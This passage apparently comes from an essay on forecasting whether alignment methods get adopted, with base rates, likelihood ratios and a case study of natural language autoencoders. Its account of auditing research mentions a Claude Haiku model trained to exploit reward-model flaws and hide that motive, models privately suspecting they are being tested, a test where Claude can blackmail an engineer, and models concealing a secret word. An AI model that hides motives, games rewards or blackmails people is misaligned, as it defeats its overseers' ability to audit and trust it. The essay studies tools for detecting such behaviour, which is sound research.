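Outsiders quickly repeated and extended the work on CCS. In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang tried Burns and colleagues' suggestion of using statements joined by "and" to find out which side of the probe meant "true". The same year, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues designed a loss that could produce almost the same probe as CCS. With a different setting, the loss seemed to produce a slightly more accurate probe.

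Neither paper settled whether CCS had found what a model knows. The problems became clear when researchers changed the data by adding negations, random words or another person's opinion. Similarly, several companies trained their own SAEs within a year, and the discouraging comparisons on practical tasks came later. Repeating an experiment under similar conditions shows that a result is real, but testing the result out of distribution is more likely to show that people have misinterpreted it.

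Research on reproducibility has the same limitation. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 162. Papers were more likely to be reproducible if they were easy to read, outlined the algorithm in code-like steps and specified their settings, and if their authors answered emails. Code release and publication venue made no detectable difference. CCS might well have passed this kind of test, since its accuracy figures were not the problem.

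Readability had the strongest association with successful reproduction, but Raff measured it by how many readings it took to implement the paper. A paper may have needed more readings because it was hard to reproduce, so the outcome could have affected the score.

Independent checks may be rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing one could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded them. The measure also misses checks done after publication, so it shows only that researchers seldom arrange outside checks before publishing.

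### Usefulness, cost and commercial value

All five adopted methods did something developers already wanted done. Of the other six, only ICM did, by training a chat assistant. CCS answered questions whose answers people already knew, and weak-to-strong generalisation used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors. Both were sensible experiments for studying a future problem, but they gave developers nothing to use immediately.

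Needing few resources helped a method get adopted but was clearly not enough. CCS needs only a small probe and no labels, and the main weak-to-strong method changes only how a model trains on labels it already has, yet neither is known to be in production. Learning from human preferences needed the most resources of the adopted methods, because people have to compare outputs, and it also took the longest to reach a product. That delay has other possible causes, including how limited language models were in 2017.

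Direct commercial value was not essential, since misuse probes and inoculation prompting had follow-through without it. It doesn't seem to be sufficient either, since ICM had it but no known follow-through, although a company could be using ICM without saying so.

People at AI companies developed the version of each adopted method that reached production, though academics had introduced linear probes years earlier. Company researchers also worked on debate, SAEs, weak-to-strong generalisation and ICM, which developers did not adopt. Developers therefore adopted five of the nine methods with company involvement and neither of the two without it, CCS and the theorems. This fits the citation data, but there may be a simpler explanation than influence. A company's own researchers know which problems its developers need to solve, and they can test a method on its models.

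### Attention at release

Developers have not adopted CCS or SAEs, the two results that people hailed most clearly, but they have adopted four methods that caused much less excitement. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger wrote that people often "got a bit carried away" with what they took from the CCS experiments. This pattern may suggest that excitement is a bad sign, but it does not establish it.

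The table can't support that conclusion, because of how the cases got into it. CCS and SAEs are there largely because people hailed them, and the adopted methods are there because developers adopted them. Suppose that 1,000 results each have a 10% chance of being hailed and, independently, a 10% chance of adoption:

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Hailed | 10 | 90 |
| Not hailed | 90 | 810 |

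Excitement makes no difference here, since the adoption rate is 10% in both rows. But suppose someone studies only results that were hailed, adopted or both. This leaves out the 810 results that were neither, so the adoption rate among unhailed results becomes 100%. Excitement then seems to predict much lower adoption, even though it is irrelevant. The table has a milder version of this problem, because it includes a few cases that were neither hailed nor adopted.

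The citation studies are better evidence on attention because they include many ordinary papers. In those studies, papers tended to get more attention if they had prominent authors, came from frontier labs or had working code.

### How much can eleven cases show?

The strongest pattern in the table is that all five adopted methods did a task people wanted done, compared with one of the other six. Randomly assigning six "yes" labels to the eleven cases would give one to every adopted method only 1.3% of the time. But the table has seven features, and the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck is about 9%.

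A bigger problem is that the methods were coded after their outcomes were known. Developers all went on to train models on human preferences, so it is easy to say now that they wanted to. In 2017 the main demonstration was a simulated robot doing a backflip, and a sceptic could reasonably have coded the task as not wanted. Similarly, a CCS enthusiast could have coded lie detection as a wanted task in 2022, since Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were keen to apply the method. With those two changes, four of the five adopted methods and two of the other six did a wanted task. Random labels would fit the outcomes at least that well about 18% of the time, so the pattern could plausibly be chance.

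The features also tend to occur together. A low-cost method for a task people want done is likely to have some commercial value and to come from a company. The cases that help to separate the features are those that have some but not others. CCS and weak-to-strong generalisation suggest that low cost is not enough if a method doesn't do a task people want done, and misuse probes and inoculation prompting suggest that a method can spread without attracting customers. Only ICM tests whether a useful method can go unused, and it would no longer be an exception if a single developer announced that it uses ICM.

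Developers have to choose a method and pay for it, so it is plausible that they would more often adopt methods that do something they want done. That makes the link between adoption and wanted tasks more believable than the statistics alone would. A fairer test would have people record the features of new results at publication, before anyone knows what will become of them, and include results that attract little notice.

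## How should a forecaster set a probability for the next claim?

A forecaster should start from how often comparable results succeeded, then adjust for what is known about the new result. This method gives roughly a one-in-five chance that, within two years, a second developer will report using natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. The alignment cases are too few and too selectively chosen to supply a good starting rate on their own, but medicine and machine learning have larger records.

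### Base rates from medicine

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed up 101 articles that leading science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each article had clearly stated that its finding could lead to a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. By October 2002, about twenty years later, this is how far the findings had got:

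| Stage reached | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use | 5 | 5% |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

A finding that nobody had tested in people within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to be tested later. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing. Findings with an author in industry reached clinical testing about eight times as fast (plausible range: three to 19). Companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to becoming products, which might also explain why company methods have succeeded in alignment.

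These articles resemble declared breakthroughs because the researchers chose them for their promise, not their outcomes. But a drug has to pass years of trials and a regulator's review, while an AI developer can try a new training method in days. So the 5% is probably too low for alignment methods, and the delays are certainly too long.

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) is more useful for forecasting whether a claim will survive. It examined 45 studies that claimed a treatment worked and had over 1,000 citations each. Later research contradicted seven of them, found much weaker or more limited benefits for another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly tested the other 11. Of the 34 tested claims, 14 (41%) turned out to be wrong or too strong. In a comparison group of less famous studies, the figure was 10 out of 30, and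 the difference could easily be due to chance.

The type of evidence mattered more than fame. Later research contradicted or weakened the findings of five of the six studies without randomisation, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. The randomised trials whose findings held up or went unchallenged had a median of 2,165 patients, and the others had a median of 624.

Two of the contradicted studies measured a stand-in for what patients care about. In one, nitric oxide improved oxygen levels in nine people with severe lung failure, but five later trials with 535 patients found no clinical benefit. In the other, hormone therapy improved women's cholesterol levels, but a later trial with 16,608 women found that it increased heart disease. Alignment researchers also rely on stand-ins, and they often have no direct measure comparable to a count of deaths to check them against.

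### Re-evaluations in machine learning

Machine learning's methods are closer to those of alignment research, and its researchers have sometimes rerun many published ideas under equal conditions. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Earlier papers had reported large gains over methods about a decade old, but they often used different networks for the methods they compared or tuned their settings on the test data. Without these advantages, the newer methods were only marginally better.

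Narang and colleagues did something similar for language models in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor, or came from people who had used the same code. A few of these later became common. Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, used a simpler form of normalisation and a gated activation function, both of kinds that had done well in these tests.

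Both studies are old and neither measured adoption, but they are still a good reason to discount a new method's reported lead until someone with no stake in the method has tuned the baseline equally hard. Alignment research has had the same problem. Arora and colleagues found that a badly chosen baseline had made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### A procedure

1. Write separate questions for the claim, the method and the idea, since contrast-consistent search (CCS) shows that they can have different fates. Say what evidence would settle each question and who decides doubtful cases.
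2. Set a deadline.
3. Find past cases that have had as much time as the new one will get, and calculate how many succeeded.
4. Adjust that rate for features of the new result.
5. Name the test whose outcome would change the estimate most.
6. Write down the forecast with its date, and calculate its Brier score when the answer is known.

The third step needs a correction when there are few cases. If none of seven methods succeeded, the raw rate is 0%, but nobody should be certain that the eighth will fail. A common remedy is

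starting rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

where k is the number of successes and n the number of cases. For zero out of seven this gives 1/9, or 11%. It hardly matters for large samples, and raises the medical rate of 5 in 101 only from 5.0% to 5.8%. The formula assumes that, before seeing any cases, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. This is generous to events that are usually rare.

For the fourth step, forecasters can use likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a feature if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. Suppose 60% of adopted methods have public code, compared with 30% of methods that aren't adopted. The likelihood ratio for public code is then 2. The forecaster converts the starting rate p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies by the ratio. For a method with public code, a starting rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25, which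 double to 0.5, or a 33% chance.

Multiplying several ratios is valid only if the features are separate pieces of evidence. A method that comes from a company is also more likely to do a job that companies want done and to be in use at that company. Giving each of these three features a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by eight for what is largely one fact, so it is safer to treat features like these as a single feature.

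### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a model's activations into English. It has the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it produces a few short paragraphs instead of a list of numbered features that someone has to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study.

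The first copy is the verbalizer. It receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation vector, the full list of activations at one point in the text. The researchers insert that vector in the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description. The second copy is the reconstructor, which reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, the two copies train together to reduce

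loss = ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activations).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

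The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. An outside researcher, Slava Chalnev, independently invented a very similar method at about the same time.

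### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", says that NLAs have meaningfully advanced people's ability to audit AI for hidden motivations. This is milder than the claim Anthropic made for SAEs in 2023, but forecasters are likely to see many announcements like it.

The most practical evidence came from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples.

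Another experiment tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Claude was completing a rhyme, and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

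Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The researchers found these signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate of these signs generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, but this rate doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On one test, where Claude can blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

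One test with a known answer used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models and to hide that it did so. An AI auditor had to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

The NLA's success depended on which layer of the network it read, and one trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive. Auditors who could search the text from the model's first stage of training usually found the answer that way, and the NLA added nothing. A real auditor may not have that text, or may not know what to search for.

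Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report two large limitations. NLA descriptions often contain fabricated details, and the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Describing each activation vector takes about 500 tokens, so describing every point in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

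### Later use and criticism

Outsiders could start immediately because Anthropic released its code and NLAs for several open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a demonstration and accepts NLAs that other people have trained. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries verbalizers on altered copies of their original models, as an auditor would often have to do. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used NLAs on models trained to conceal a secret word and recovered the word from most of them. On a harder task, detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, NLAs beat a method that used only outputs but did worse than the best existing tools.

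The most worrying result comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which describes an attempt to retrain an NLA on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers changed only the summaries used at the start. First they added a sentence to each one saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training soon removed it, since it was no help in reconstructing anything. Then they asked Claude to write summaries that were false:

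| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The scores were almost the same, although one NLA produced about ten times as many plausible claims. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, still reached 0.67. Even with normal summaries, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

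Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the researchers used a fifth of the data Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were supported. But its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which is further evidence that the score is a poor measure of truth. CCS and SAEs had the same weakness.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general argument that a description can be good enough to pick out an activation vector and still be wrong about what the activations do. Its example is an explanation with two claims, that some state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the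 reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

Anthropic's researchers partly addressed this by confirming their main case studies with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is available for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden goals, where people most want the tool. They also point out that the tests of suspicion don't settle what the NLA detected, because a model that represented a prompt as artificial without believing it was being tested would have produced the same pattern.

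### Three questions about NLAs

Suitable questions, all with a deadline of 7 May 2028, would be:

- **The claim:** Will researchers outside Anthropic publish a test in which an NLA's statements about a model's hidden reasoning are right more often than guesses by a similar model that sees only the text?
- **The method:** Will a developer other than Anthropic say that it used an NLA to check or improve a model it released?
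- **The idea:** Will any developer say the same of a different method that turns activations into free text?

For the method question, an NLA must have a verbalizer and a reconstructor that were trained together, and experiments unconnected to a release don't count. Anthropic itself already meets this standard, since it used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

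The starting rate should come from alignment results published at least two years ago. Seven of the eleven compared earlier qualify: learning from human preferences, Constitutional AI, CCS, SAEs, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate and the theorems. Only Constitutional AI plausibly gained a second adopter within two years of publication. Google's first technical report on Gemini, from December 2023, describes a method, loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, for making training data. With one success in seven, Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting rate of (1 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 22%.

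Misuse probes, which are less than two years old as monitors, spread from one company to another in about a year. Inoculation prompting and Internal Coherence Maximization are also less than two years old, but neither has a known second adopter. Counting the probes as a second success while leaving out the other two methods would inflate the rate.

The next step is to adjust for what is known about NLAs. The first three ratios below are illustrative:

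| Feature | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Does a job developers want done, and its inventor already uses it | 2 |
| Expensive to train and run | 0.7 |
| Serious doubts about whether its explanations are true | 0.8 |
| No known second adopter after seven months | 0.71 |

The eleven cases give some support to the ratio of 2. With the two most doubtful judgements reversed, four of the five adopted methods and two of the six others did a wanted task. Applying the small-sample formula to both groups gives 5/7 and 3/8, a ratio of 1.9. These figures cover adoption by any developer and don't count SAEs as adopted, so they are only a rough guide here.

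Cost gets a fairly mild penalty because an auditor can read a few hundred well-chosen points, whereas a misuse monitor has to read everything. The doubts about truth also count once, although several people have raised them, because they are versions of the same problem. Public code gets no adjustment because CCS and SAEs had it too, and neither has a known second adopter, although Anthropic itself used SAE features to check a finding from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

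The last ratio compares the probability of seeing no second adopter in the first seven months under two assumptions. That probability is 17/24, or 0.71, if a second adopter will appear at a random time in the 24 months, and 1 if none will ever appear.

The starting odds are 2/7, so the final odds are

2/7 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.23,

and the probability is 0.23 / 1.23, or about 18%.

### How much the answer depends on the choices

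| Change | Starting rate | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 18% |
| Google's loose version of Constitutional AI doesn't count | 11% | 9% |
| Start from the medical rate for licensed treatments | 6% | 5% |
| Start from adoption in all eleven cases, by any developer and at any time | 46% | 40% |
| Split the first feature into three and give each a ratio of 2 | 22% | 48% |

A single judgement about one old case halves the estimate, and triple-counting the same evidence more than doubles it. Of the figures based on real cases, the 40% is the least trustworthy, because some of the eleven cases are in the comparison only because developers adopted them. Counting Anthropic's use of SAEs in its audit as a sixth adoption would raise the 40% to 48%. A forecaster could defend anything from about 10% to 30%. A forecast of 18% will get a Brier score of 0.03 if the answer is "no" and 0.67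 if it is "yes".

The idea question should get a higher probability than the method question because a developer that likes the idea has many versions to choose from, and using any of them would count. Several groups have already built other tools that describe activations in words, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents another way of reading concepts from activations.

The test in the claim question would change the estimate most. Researchers would train models with several different hidden motives, have an NLA describe the models' reasoning, and compare those descriptions with guesses from a model that saw only the text. Anthropic's auditing game was a step towards this, but it used one model with one motive. The comparison would also address what *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls the usual objection to such methods,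 that the verbalizer may just be rewriting the nearby text.

A clear success in the test might change the ratio for doubts about truth from 0.8 to 2, which would raise the forecast to 36%. A clear failure might change it to 0.3 and lower the forecast to 8%. These two forecasts average out to today's 18% only if the chance of success is a little under 40%. A forecaster who thinks success is much more likely than that should raise the estimate now.

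### Does AI-assisted research make old base rates obsolete?

These cases all date from when people did most of the research. AI agents can now run many alignment experiments themselves, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A two-year window may therefore contain far more research than it used to.

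How much more is unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, published in September, judged that model well below the company's own researchers and engineers, and judged its effect on the speed of AI research to be in line with existing trends. Those trends were already fast, and the newer model is more capable.

A forecaster can include a guess about speed in the calculation. Suppose everything now happens three times as fast, so that two years are worth six of the old ones. Learning from human preferences then becomes a second success, because Anthropic released Claude, which it had trained partly on human comparisons, less than six years after the 2017 paper. The starting rate rises to 3/9, or 33%, and the final probability to 28%. The increase is modest because most of the seven didn't fail for lack of time. CCS, debate and the theorems still have no known adopter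 after four years or more. (SAEs and weak-to-strong generalisation are only about three years old, so counting them as failures here is a guess.)

Faster research also produces competing methods sooner. A company that wants to read its models' activations in 2028 may have a dozen newer tools to choose from, which would make the general idea more likely to spread but this particular method less likely to be adopted. The question also requires a company to describe its internal audits in public, and AI may not speed up that decision.

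Delays are the least reliable part of the old record. The twenty years in the medical study are no guide to AI, and even the year critics took to work out what was wrong with CCS now looks slow, since outsiders had retrained, reused and criticised NLAs within about five months. A forecaster should therefore revisit an estimate like this every few months and lower it a little each time if no second developer has appeared. By May 2027, with half the window gone and no other news, the same calculation would give about 14%.
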